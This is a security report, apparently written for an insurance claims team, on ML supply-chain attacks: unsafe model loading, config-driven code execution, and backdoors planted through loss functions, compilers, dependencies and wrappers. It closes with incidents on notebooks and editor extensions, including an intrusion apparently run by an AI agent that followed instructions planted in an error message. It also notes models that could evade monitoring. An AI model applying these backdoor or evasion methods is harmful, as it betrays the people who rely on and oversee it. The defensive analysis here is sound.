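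The researchers also asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they felt loading a shared model with different settings. They recruited 62 people through social media and personal contacts and analysed the 53 who had shared or loaded models before. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when Keras's safe mode was on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's weights-only mode, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number worried fell from 28 to 13. Keras's safe mode reassured respondents more, although it is the weaker protection. The word "safe" may explain this, but respondents also read in the PyTorch question that they would have to get the model's code separately, which could have put them off. Of the 53, 39 said that a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable. The sample is small and not random, so it is weak evidence of how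 common these beliefs are.

### Code that comes with the model

A new kind of model often needs new code. For example, if its designers invent a different way of tracking the order of words, the weights are useless without the Python files that implement it. The transformers library can download these files with the model and run them, but only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code then runs with all of the user's rights, even if the weights are stored in the safetensors format.

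Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with such code on the five platforms they studied. Hugging Face had 36,697 of them, only 1.74% of its models. On two small collections of models, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, every repository had it. The researchers found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading. They checked these with three programs that look for insecure code (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) and one that looks for traces of known malware (YARA).

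The results are less alarming than the totals suggest. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there concerned `assert`, a Python statement for checking assumptions, which is rarely a security problem. Nearly all of CodeQL's alerts came from one rule about comparing secrets. YARA flagged 7% of the repositories, mostly because files resembled a format for 3D drawings, and the study found no clear evidence of malware. Semgrep's findings matter more. It flagged 4.6% of the repositories, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified there were unsafe deserialisation, so code that a user has decided to trust may itself open a pickle file that the user has not considered.

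Siddiq and colleagues also ran several scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses, and these found nothing in the code that runs on loading. The scanners are designed for model files, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the Python code next to those files is safe. Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution by hand. None of the platforms isolates custom code while it runs.

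More than 600 online discussions about the setting show that some developers misunderstand it. Some thought it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed revision of the repository. Developers who use the setting also need to fix the revision, because someone who steals the uploader's account can change the code after a user has read it. If the claims team must use such a model, it should read the code, name that revision in its own program, and run the model without access to the team's credentials.

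### Code execution through configuration files

Turning the setting off does not protect a team whose libraries call functions named in a configuration file. Many projects use Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, to build complicated models from a text file. Hydra's `instantiate` function reads the name of a Python class from the file, imports the class and creates an object with the arguments given there. It also accepts the name of any function, which it then calls.

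Unit 42 found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple passed settings from downloaded models to this function without checking them. Salesforce's library and Apple's, which was developed with a Swiss university, worked only with safetensors. Without changing the weights, an attacker could put a command in the configuration file beside them or, with Apple's library, in the metadata of the safetensors file. NVIDIA's library, NeMo, had probably had the flaw since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used its format.

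All three developers fixed their libraries in 2025 after Unit 42 warned them, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had seen no attacks that used the flaw. NeMo now imports the object named in the file and checks what it is before calling it. Checking the name alone wouldn't be enough, because a Python function can have several names, and a harmless-looking name may refer to a dangerous function. Cherny has since reported another flaw in NeMo that lets an attacker's code run when someone imports a malicious model.

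Hydra itself received a CVE on 21 August 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, version 1.3.4 fixes the problem by blocking dangerous targets. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* says this is not enough, because the new version checks the name in the file against a list of forbidden names, and an attacker can use a different name for the same function. In Hydra 1.4, the application instead lists the functions it permits, and Hydra refuses all others.

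Chainguard's *CVE-2026-68508* gives the flaw a severity of 7.8. The flaw can only harm people whose software passes an outsider's configuration to Hydra, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026). In October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of those libraries used Hydra in some way, but nobody has said how many were vulnerable. The claims team would have to check each library it uses.

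### Flagged models in other people's software

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 (22%) of them in 5,040 GitHub repositories. People had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones, and 1,239 web applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model. One flagged model for classifying text sentiment appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

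These numbers measure exposure to flagged files, and a flagged file is often harmless. The model with the most references was a test file belonging to Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or contents. Some of these developers may have checked a model before writing the code, which this method would miss, but their programs would not detect it if someone replaced the model later.

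### Scanning, restricting and observing

A static scanner reads a model file without loading it and looks for functions that its makers have listed as dangerous. An attacker can evade it by using a function that is not on the list, or by reaching a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built one model using each method, and both got past two leading scanners.

A restricted loader permits only certain functions. PyTorch's weights-only mode starts with the same short list for everyone, but PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which types of object a normal model contains and which functions are needed to rebuild them. If a file needs anything else, PickleBall inserts a dummy object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. PickleBall takes less than 30 seconds to analyse a library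 and adds little to the loading time. In a test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, compared with 62.3% for weights-only mode, and blocked all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still do damage by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

Users can also load the model in an isolated environment and observe what it does. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, built a tool called RE-MOAT to do this. It records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Models that use the same library make much the same requests, so the researchers could describe normal behaviour for PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow in 27 rules. RE-MOAT reports anything else, such as a network connection while a local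 file is loading.

The researchers compared RE-MOAT with other tools on a slightly corrected version of the PickleBall collection. They also changed the labels of 21 models from malicious to harmless. Eighteen of these did little more than print a message, and the other three failed or never ran their hidden code.

| Tool | Method | False alarms, original labels | Missed, original labels | False alarms, new labels | Missed, new labels |
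|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan | 6.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| ModelTracer | Observes loading, looks for a few suspicious actions | 0.4% | 47.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| Weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | Lists of permitted functions | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, one list per library | 20.5% | 0% | 26.5% | 0% |
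| RE-MOAT | Observes loading, reports anything unusual | 0% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels. These labels are reasonable for judging whether a model harmed the computer, but a team choosing a model would probably want to know that it runs hidden code, even if the code only prints a greeting. The false-alarm rates also depend on the choice of models. Weights-only mode refused 38% of the harmless models in this collection but affected only 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories, because the collection favours libraries with unusual object types.

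In a larger test, RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which turned out to be malicious. Malicious files are so rare in this set that a scanner with ModelScan's rates under the original labels would find about 21 of the 23 but also raise about 4,900 false alarms. People who see 230 false alarms for each real one will soon stop reading them. The number of false alarms could differ in practice, since ModelScan's rate comes from a few hundred selected pickles.

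Nobody checked the files that RE-MOAT passed, so its miss rate in this test is unknown. The researchers left out 10,815 files that needed additional libraries. They also loaded the models without running them, so the test would have missed an attack that waits for the first request. In smaller tests, where they also ran models, RE-MOAT detected all 31 exploits they tried, including four for a Keras flaw that was not yet public. It has no defence against a model that checks for monitoring and does not attack if it finds any. The researchers knew of no real model that does this, but attackers have had little reason to build one so far.

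### What a safer format leaves open

If the claims team picks a model of a standard type, safetensors solves most of the problem. The transformers library contains the code for such models, so the team can leave `trust_remote_code` off and set the library to load only safetensors weights. Many repositories offer the same weights as safetensors and as a pickle, and this setting stops the library from falling back on the pickle. The team still has to keep its loading software up to date and check whether any of its libraries call functions named in a configuration file.

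Some models are available only as pickle files. The team can load one with weights-only mode or PickleBall in a temporary container with no credentials or network access, save the weights as safetensors, and delete the rest. If the loader blocks the model, choosing another usually takes less work than investigating why.

No format protects against weights that someone has trained to misbehave. A model that recommends payment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase is only a set of numbers, and it passes every check described here. A digital signature can prove who published the weights, but the publisher may be the attacker.

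## Can tampered library code change a model without anyone noticing?

A package that steals credentials, as the malicious LiteLLM releases did, has to open files and send their contents to another machine, and security software looks for both. But code that alters a model can work entirely through ordinary arithmetic, inside a program that already does billions of calculations. After a theft, the team removes the package and replaces the stolen credentials. If the package changed a model during training, the change stays in the weights even after the package is removed.

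Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or pattern of pixels.

Tampered code could add a backdoor at several points in the claims team's work. The training program loads letters in small batches, in an order set by random numbers. For each batch, a loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce that error. After training, a compiler may translate the model into faster code for a particular processor. A wrapper, the program around the finished model, turns each request into a prompt and formats the reply.

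### The loss function and the order of the data

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, attacked the loss function. Their attacker never sees the training data or the finished model and can change only the code that computes the loss. For each batch, that code does the following:

1. It computes the normal loss on the real examples.
2. It copies the examples, adds the trigger, and labels the copies with the answer the attacker wants.
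3. It computes a second loss on the copies.
4. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses, α₀ × normal loss + α₁ × backdoor loss.

The rest of the program then reduces this sum as usual, which teaches the model both tasks. The coefficients α₀ and α₁ are hard to choose. If α₁ is too large, the model gets worse at its real job, and if it is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. The attacker cannot experiment, so the code calculates the coefficients during training. It finds a compromise between the tasks by working out the direction in which each loss would push the model's weights, then picking the coefficients (positive and adding up to 1) that make the combined push as small as possible.

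| Model's task | Trigger | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Success on the backdoor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | Nine pixels | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognise objects | One pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Count faces | One pixel | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% at identifying four chosen people |
| Rate film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

The film review example is closest to the claims team's case, because an innocent person can write text that contains the trigger. An attacker could choose a repair shop's name as the trigger and make the model recommend payment whenever a letter mentions the shop.

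An accuracy test would not reveal this, because few or none of the test letters mention the shop. Inspecting the training data would not help either, since the doctored copies exist only in memory while the program runs. Software tests could check the loss function, but in 2020 the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch projects, including transformers, checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also evaded tools that search finished models for backdoors. They did this by adding a third loss that penalised whatever the tool looked for, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

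The attack takes extra time and memory. A team could notice this if it knew how long training should take on its own hardware, but the attacker can reduce the overhead by altering only one batch in ten.

An attacker can also change only the order of the training examples, leaving the examples and their labels intact. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, so a carefully chosen sequence of normal examples can push the model in roughly the same direction as doctored ones, though much less reliably. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists a 2021 attack of this kind with a success rate of about 45%, ranging from 16% to 91%.

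### Random numbers

Some safety measures depend on random numbers. In randomised smoothing, for example, a program adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. If the answer is stable, the program certifies that small changes to the input will not alter it. If someone weakens the noise, the answer looks more stable than it is, and the certificate is wrong even though the model has not changed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson studied attacks on randomised smoothing through the random number generator in *Machine learning needs better randomness standards* (2024).

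*DiffusionHijack* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and refining it. The attack replaces the source of the noise without changing the stored model, so inspecting the weights does not detect it.

### Compilers

Clifford and colleagues put a backdoor into TVM, a widely used compiler for machine learning models. Their version adds a small test to the compiled program that checks the input for a trigger. If the trigger is present, the program returns the attacker's answer instead of the model's. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on other inputs.

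The triggers are hard to find by chance. In images, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which each of the three colour values either matches a chosen shade or differs from it by one step. These 300 binary choices give 2^300 possible patches, and people cannot see the one-step differences. In text, the trigger is the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". The example in the paper has 9^7, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns, and the chosen one does not occur in Wikipedia. The text version is much weaker, because a determined defender who knew the scheme could try every pattern.

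A victim could get the backdoor by downloading a model someone else compiled, by installing a compiler without checking that it matches its source code, or by using a compiler whose maintainers accepted a malicious contribution. Searching the finished program for the backdoor is slow. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that the compiler does not need to be malicious. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers merge and reorder calculations to save time, which changed the outputs in their tests by about a millionth at most. That is normally harmless, but an attacker can build a model in which it matters:

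1. The attacker picks an early layer that passes on only values above a threshold.
2. They design a trigger that makes the values there unusually large.
3. They set the threshold just above the values that the original model produces for triggered inputs and just below those that the compiled model produces.
4. They train the later layers to give the attacker's answer whenever a value gets through.

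The researchers tried this on six image models with three official compilers, on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs, while the compiled models' predictions matched the originals' on at least 99.9% of normal inputs. The trigger also worked on 99% of inputs for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

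This attack arrives in a downloaded model, so checking the team's libraries would not stop it. The claims team already plans to train the model further, which weakens the attack. In three of the image models, further training reduced the attack's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found that compiling them with an untampered compiler could change the answers of 31. They searched for images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change which came first. An attacker would have far less control over such a model than over one built to change its answers when compiled.

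### Python packages that overwrite one another

The attacks on loss functions and compilers require control of particular code. Gao and colleagues argued in 2025 that an attacker can use almost any Python dependency, because all the packages in a running program share its memory. The attacker they describe needs to know which framework the victim uses and to get code into one of the packages it depends on. They assume that the victim already watches for suspicious system calls and network traffic.

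When a program imports a package, that package can replace functions and settings in any other package. For example, a dependency can change PyTorch's stored value of pi to 3, and the rest of the program will use 3. When the program calls one of the package's functions, that function can also change the caller's variables, including ones that weren't passed to it. An attacker can hide the code in a compiled extension and keep its source private.

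One example weakens a model's robustness by changing how a program shrinks images. Some methods average all the pixels in an area, while others keep a few and discard the rest. If a program uses the second kind, an attacker can craft an image that looks harmless at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk. A single line in a dependency can make the name of the safe method refer to the unsafe one. The victim's code still names the safe method, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

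Other examples disable defences. Some services detect attempts to copy a model by looking for queries on which the model's top two answers have nearly equal scores. A dependency can replace the function that calculates the scores so that the gap between the top two looks larger, without changing the answers. If a service sends prompts to a separate program that checks for harmful requests, the dependency can send that program a harmless prompt instead. It can also create a backdoor without any training by replacing the function that runs the model, or add an instruction to every prompt telling the model to ignore its rules when a user types a trigger word.

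The same access lets an attacker steal a model without extra network traffic. Malicious code can hide the weights in the images that the model returns, by changing the last bit of each colour value. An image of 256 by 256 pixels can hold 24 kilobytes of hidden data. Copying a 14-gigabyte model would take about 570,000 images, so the method suits small models or thefts spread over a long period.

Gao and colleagues present all this as short code sketches. They did not attack a working service or measure success rates, and the numbers in their paper come from the dependency counts and the survey of GitHub threads described earlier. The overwriting very likely works, since it relies on how Python normally behaves. The paper does not establish how long such code would go unnoticed in a popular package.

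The argument by Gao and colleagues also undermines a defence that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed in 2020, which was to record the sequence of calculations in a clean training step, sign the record, and compare every later step with it. The backdoor loss needs an extra pass through the model, which would show up in the comparison. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that the attacker could change only the loss code. According to Gao and colleagues, a malicious dependency can overwrite both the function that does the checking and the record it uses. A checker in a separate process would be safer, but Gao and colleagues think it would be too complicated. They recommend moving security-critical software to compiled languages. This would only partly help, because libraries in a compiled program usually share memory too.

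### The wrapper around a finished model

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, alters its wrapper and metadata (a settings file) but not the model itself, and republishes the bundle. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains one fingerprint of the marker and one of the wrapper. When both match, the wrapper changes the model's reply. Someone who scans either file alone sees only part of the mechanism.

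The researchers tested fifteen models with harmless changes, mainly a visible banner. In the five models of the main test, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of replies. Scanners and filters reduced this to between 68% and 82%. Accuracy barely changed on most tasks, because the wrapper added text around the model's answer and the scoring ignored that text. On one sentiment test, for example, accuracy was 91.3% with the clean wrapper and 90.8% with the altered one. Changing the order of recommendations worked only 17% of the time, because few replies contained a list to reorder.

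The attack needs a secret key to check the marker's fingerprint. The key is not in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the victim's system, and an attacker who can do that may have easier options. A simpler wrapper could work without the key but would be easier to detect. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack if users check for the original publisher's signature and not just any valid one, but signing only the weights does not help.

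### Which checks would catch a change

None of these researchers tested their attacks against reproducible builds or fixed random seeds, so much of this table is inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Run requests on two independent stacks | Reproducible builds | Review of changed code | Fixed random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | No, both load the same weights | Only if the published source is clean | Yes, if the reviewer understands the loss | Only against a run with clean code |
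| Random number generator | Yes, if each stack has its own | Only if the published source is clean | Possibly | Yes, against a second version of the same generator |
| Malicious compiler | Yes, once a trigger arrives | Only if the published source is clean | Only if the backdoor is in the source | No |
| Crafted model, honest compiler | Yes, if one copy is uncompiled | No | No | No |
| Overwritten Python function | Yes, if only one stack has the package | Only if the published source is clean | Yes, with machine learning expertise | Rarely |
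| Altered wrapper | Only if the wrappers differ | No | Probably, since it is readable text | No |

A team can compare two software stacks by running the same model with different libraries and compilers and looking for different answers. Doing this before release finds changes that affect ordinary inputs, such as the unsafe way of shrinking images, especially if the team compares scores as well as final answers. It misses backdoors, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. The team has to compare answers to live requests to catch those, which roughly doubles the cost of running the model.

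Comparing a model's outputs on two software stacks can miss tampering, depending on which stacks are used. Chen and colleagues built one model whose trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor but no better than chance in five other settings. Another model's trigger worked in all six settings, so two compiled copies would have agreed on the wrong answer. In both cases, an uncompiled copy would have disagreed with the compiled one. Two stacks can also give the same wrong answer if both install the same malicious dependency.

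A model's answers can change after compilation even when nobody has tampered with the code. In the same experiments, clean image models gave the same answer before and after compilation at least 99.94% of the time, so a service with 10,000 requests a day might see up to six false alarms daily. Written replies are harder to compare because one different word early in a reply can change everything after it. The claims team could compare just the recommendation to pay or refuse, not the whole reply.

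Clifford and colleagues advise against using several compilers because each one gives attackers another way in. They object to dividing one model among compilers, where a single infected compiler can be enough to compromise the model. If each of two compilers builds a complete copy and the copies are compared, an attacker has to infect both compilers to stay hidden. However, the second compiler also adds code that could steal a password.

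A build is reproducible if independent people who start from the same source code get identical files. Comparing the published files with a fresh build would have exposed the LiteLLM release of March 2026, which contained code missing from the public source. This comparison doesn't detect malicious code that the maintainers have accepted into the source. Only 11 of the 50 machine learning projects that Gao and colleagues surveyed had ten or more discussions of reproducible builds.

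Automatic scanners look for dangerous operations, so they would miss a line that only changes how a program shrinks images. Code review could, in principle, catch such a change. Gao and colleagues suggest searching every dependency for code that overwrites another package's variables. Packages rarely do this, so the search should return few enough results for an expert to read. Compiled extensions without source code would need to be checked separately.

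A fixed seed makes a random number generator produce the same sequence each time. If a team repeats a training run with the same seed after updating one library and gets a different model, it has a reason to inspect the update. But legitimate updates also change results, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that training on graphics processors varies with the hardware and operating system. Comparing runs also cannot reveal tampering that was present from the first run, since the same malicious code will produce the same backdoor.

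### Known cases

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the researchers controlled both the attack and the victim. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real attacks on machine learning frameworks had targeted the computer rather than the model. The closest real case they mention is insider sabotage by the ByteDance intern, and they do not say how the intern did it.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this, because a good backdoor leaves a model's accuracy unchanged and few teams run a check that would find one. Still, the people who got malware into LiteLLM could have tampered with models on thousands of machines, and as far as anyone has reported, they stole keys instead.

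## How are notebooks, code editors and coding assistants attacked?

The researchers on the claims team spend most of their day in a notebook and a code editor, often with an AI assistant that writes and runs code for them. All of these tools are designed to run commands with the researcher's permissions. An attacker only needs to insert a command among the legitimate ones, without having to defeat a safe mode or a restricted loader.

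### How a notebook works

A notebook looks like a web page, but the page does no computing. When a researcher runs a piece of code:

1. The browser sends the code to a server program, usually over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time.
2. The server passes the code to a Python process that holds the data and variables from earlier steps.
3. That process runs the code and returns the result for the browser to display.

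The server is designed to run any code it receives, including dangerous commands. Anyone who can send it messages can read the claims letters, the credential files and the environment variables. Many notebook servers also offer a terminal in the browser, which sends commands straight to the operating system.

By default, Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on and requires a random token that it generates at startup. People often disable both protections. For example, they make Jupyter listen on every network address so that they can open it on a cluster from a laptop, and they set an empty token to avoid copying one each time. Either change alone leaves some protection, but together they give a command line to anyone who finds the server. An encrypted SSH tunnel from the laptop to the cluster makes both changes unnecessary.

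### The marimo flaw

Marimo is a newer alternative to Jupyter. On 8 April 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-39987, a flaw with a severity of 9.3. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) explains that the server's endpoint (connection address) for the terminal lacked the login check that other endpoints had. Setting a password therefore gave no protection against this flaw. According to the security company Endor Labs, marimo commonly runs as root, the user with unlimited rights, in default Docker images.

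Sysdig, a cloud security company, listed versions up to 0.20.4 as affected, but marimo's notice lists versions up to 0.22.5. Someone running a version in between could have read Sysdig's lower number and decided not to upgrade. Version 0.23.0 fixes the flaw.

Sysdig set up decoy marimo servers with realistic fake credentials within hours of the disclosure. The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure. The attacker ran a short script to confirm that commands worked, left after nine seconds, and came back two minutes later to look around by hand. In a later session of under three minutes, they opened a settings file containing Amazon cloud keys and searched for SSH keys. An hour after that, they returned and read the same file again, but they installed nothing in any of the sessions.

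Users had at most 9 hours and 41 minutes before the first attack, because Sysdig could see only attacks on its own decoys. Even without a ready-made exploit, attacking this quickly took little work, since opening one connection was enough. Sysdig says that no public exploit existed and that the attacker worked from the description in the notice, while Endor Labs says that the notice contains a full demonstration. Sysdig suggests that such speed implies attackers use AI to read security notices, but it also found that this attacker had explored the server manually.

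Teams that depend on vulnerability scanners would have learned of the flaw too late, because it had no CVE number when the attacks began and a scanner that looks for CVEs could not report it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, two weeks after the first attack, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

In *CVE-2026-39987 update*, Clark (2026) counted 662 attack events on Sysdig's servers between 11 and 14 April. Once inside, attackers most often copied environment variables. One attacker tried more than 15 ways to make the server connect back to their own machine. When these failed, they took a database login from the environment and used it to explore a PostgreSQL database. Another used a stolen password to copy everything in a Redis database, including an administrator's session token. A third installed malware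 from a Hugging Face page whose name resembled "VS Code". The page hosted no model, so a scanner for malicious models would have had nothing to inspect.

### Was an AI agent behind the May intrusions?

On 10 May an attacker used the marimo flaw to steal two cloud credentials, used those to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's secrets store, and used that key to reach another server and copy an internal database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, says the whole attack took under an hour, but the article's timeline runs to about 69 minutes. The attacker did nothing visible for most of that time. Six minutes passed between the first use of a stolen cloud key and the last database query.

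Clark concludes that a language model chose the later steps as it went along, and gives four reasons:

- The attacker copied tables that suited a typical AI application, although nothing on the server identified the application.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands, which arrived every few seconds from six addresses.
- The commands limited and separated their output in ways that help a program read it.
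- Passwords and names found in one step turned up in the next.

Clark concedes that a careful person could write a script with any one of the formatting signs. The attacker listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one and may have picked from that list, which weakens the argument about the tables. The comment is better evidence that a model wrote the commands, though a person might have been supervising it.

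A second intrusion, on 29 May, included a stronger test of whether an AI agent was carrying out the attack. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an instruction planted inside an error message, pointing to another address on the server. The attacker's software requested that address, which a person or an ordinary script would not have done. This attacker also got out of the notebook's container, which had access to the control socket of Docker, the program that runs containers. Anyone who can use that socket can start a new container with full access to the host machine. The attacker then read the passwords that the cluster stored for other services.

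An upgrade or a firewall that kept outsiders from reaching the notebook would have stopped either attack, and AI made little difference to that. The firewall is the better protection because it works even if marimo's developers missed a login check. For the same reason, a login page in front of the whole server is safer than the notebook's own login page.

### Servers on the developer's own machine

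A web page open in a researcher's browser can try to connect by WebSocket to a server on the researcher's machine, even if that server is kept off the network. The server therefore has to check where the request comes from.

In 2025 the editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, ran a local server that made no such check. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) warns that a malicious website could connect to it and potentially run commands. OSV's *CVE-2025-52882* specifies that in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the website could read any of the user's files, but could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. Anthropic released a fix on 13 June 2025, ten days before it published the advisory. Claude Code updates the extension automatically, but the advisory told users to check that they had version 1.0.24 or later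 and to restart the editor.

### Editor extensions

An extension adds a feature to the editor, such as support for a programming language or a colour theme. In VS Code and editors built from its code, extensions run as ordinary programs. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Help Net Security that extensions have full access to everything on a developer's machine, including cloud keys (*TeamPCP breached GitHub's internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension*, 2026).

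VS Code users get extensions from Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft's terms don't allow other editors to use it, so Cursor and Windsurf, two popular editors with built-in AI, rely on Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Two researchers on the claims team could install what looks like the same extension from different marketplaces, and only one might get malware.

Some malicious extensions imitate real ones. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the Solidity language in Cursor. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake ranked fourth in Open VSX's search results and the real one eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) describes a larger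 set from the summer of 2026. Most sent the attacker little more than the machine's name, but 19 also sent which code project was open and which build system the editor was running in, which would help an attacker choose a target.

Some malicious extensions work as advertised. The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs* (2026) reports on two AI coding assistants that answered questions properly while sending every file the user opened, and every edit, to servers in China. Both were still in Microsoft's marketplace when researchers published the finding. An AI assistant has to send code to a server to work, so a user who looked at the network traffic might not have found it odd.

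Attackers can also take over an extension that people already have. GlassWorm, a campaign that the security company Koi discovered in October 2025, hid its code in invisible characters, according to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*. Koi called it a self-spreading worm. The Eclipse Foundation disputes this in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), saying that the malware did not spread by itself, although it stole credentials that could help it reach more extensions. The Foundation also said that all known malicious extensions had been removed and declared the incident closed.

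The GlassWorm campaign continued anyway. In January 2026, someone used a developer's compromised credentials to put GlassWorm into four established extensions, three of which were still available three days later (*Open VSX Supply Chain Attack Used Compromised Dev Account to Spread GlassWorm*, The Hacker News, 2026). In October 2026, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) linked the campaign to two colour themes with thousands of installations across both marketplaces.

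### Eighteen minutes in May 2026

According to *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), the compromise of Nx Console, an extension for managing large code projects, began when a contributor installed a malicious package on 11 May. The contributor was working in a project whose settings were meant to make pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, reject any package less than seven days old. But the project also required an older version of pnpm, which lacked this feature and ignored the setting without a warning. That version installed the malicious package, which was 77 minutes old. Just over a minute later, the attacker was using the contributor's GitHub token.

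On 18 May the attacker published a poisoned version of Nx Console under the contributor's name. The developers already required a second person to approve releases of their main product, but not of this extension. The upload passed automated checks at both Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers about each upload, and a maintainer who was not expecting an upload removed the extension about 17 minutes after it appeared. Open VSX sends no such email, and nobody thought to look there until later, so the extension stayed up there for 36 minutes.

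The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that one of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. TeamPCP, the group that had poisoned LiteLLM in March, copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

Automatic updates made such a short attack worthwhile. Raphael Silva of Aikido told The Hacker News that they give anyone who controls a release a direct channel to every machine with the extension, and that marketplaces impose no wait between publication and delivery. Silva said editors turn on automatic updates because most developers never update anything by hand, so many would otherwise run old code with known flaws.

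On 29 October 2026 a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX. AI developers use this tool daily, so the attack could easily have affected the claims team. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine and opened a tunnel to the attacker's server, which stayed open after the user closed the editor. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets, so the attacker could see which machines were worth logging in to.

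Cursor said the extension was available in its marketplace for about 11 hours. It also said the extension couldn't turn on remote login on most Mac and Windows machines because it lacked the necessary administrator rights. On a machine where remote login was already on, the attacker's key would have worked. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor shut down the whole marketplace as a precaution and rebuilt it.

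| Extension | Date | Reported reach | Problem with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Solidity extension | 2025 | 54,000 downloads | Says little about real users; a successor soon showed 2 million |
| GlassWorm, first wave | October 2025 | 35,800 downloads | The Eclipse Foundation says bots inflated it |
| Two AI assistants | January 2026 | 1.5 million installs | Installs, not people |
| GlassWorm, four established extensions | January 2026 | Over 22,000 downloads | Counts downloads before the malicious versions |
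| Nx Console | May 2026 | 28 installs on Microsoft's marketplace | The developers' own data show about 6,000 activations |
| Claude Code | October 2026 | At most 5,000 users | An upper limit from Cursor |

The two Nx Console figures differ by a factor of more than 200. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's count might leave out updates, which would exclude most of the people at risk, while one person can activate an extension several times. None of these numbers is a good guide to the damage, because the attack on GitHub needed only one employee's machine.

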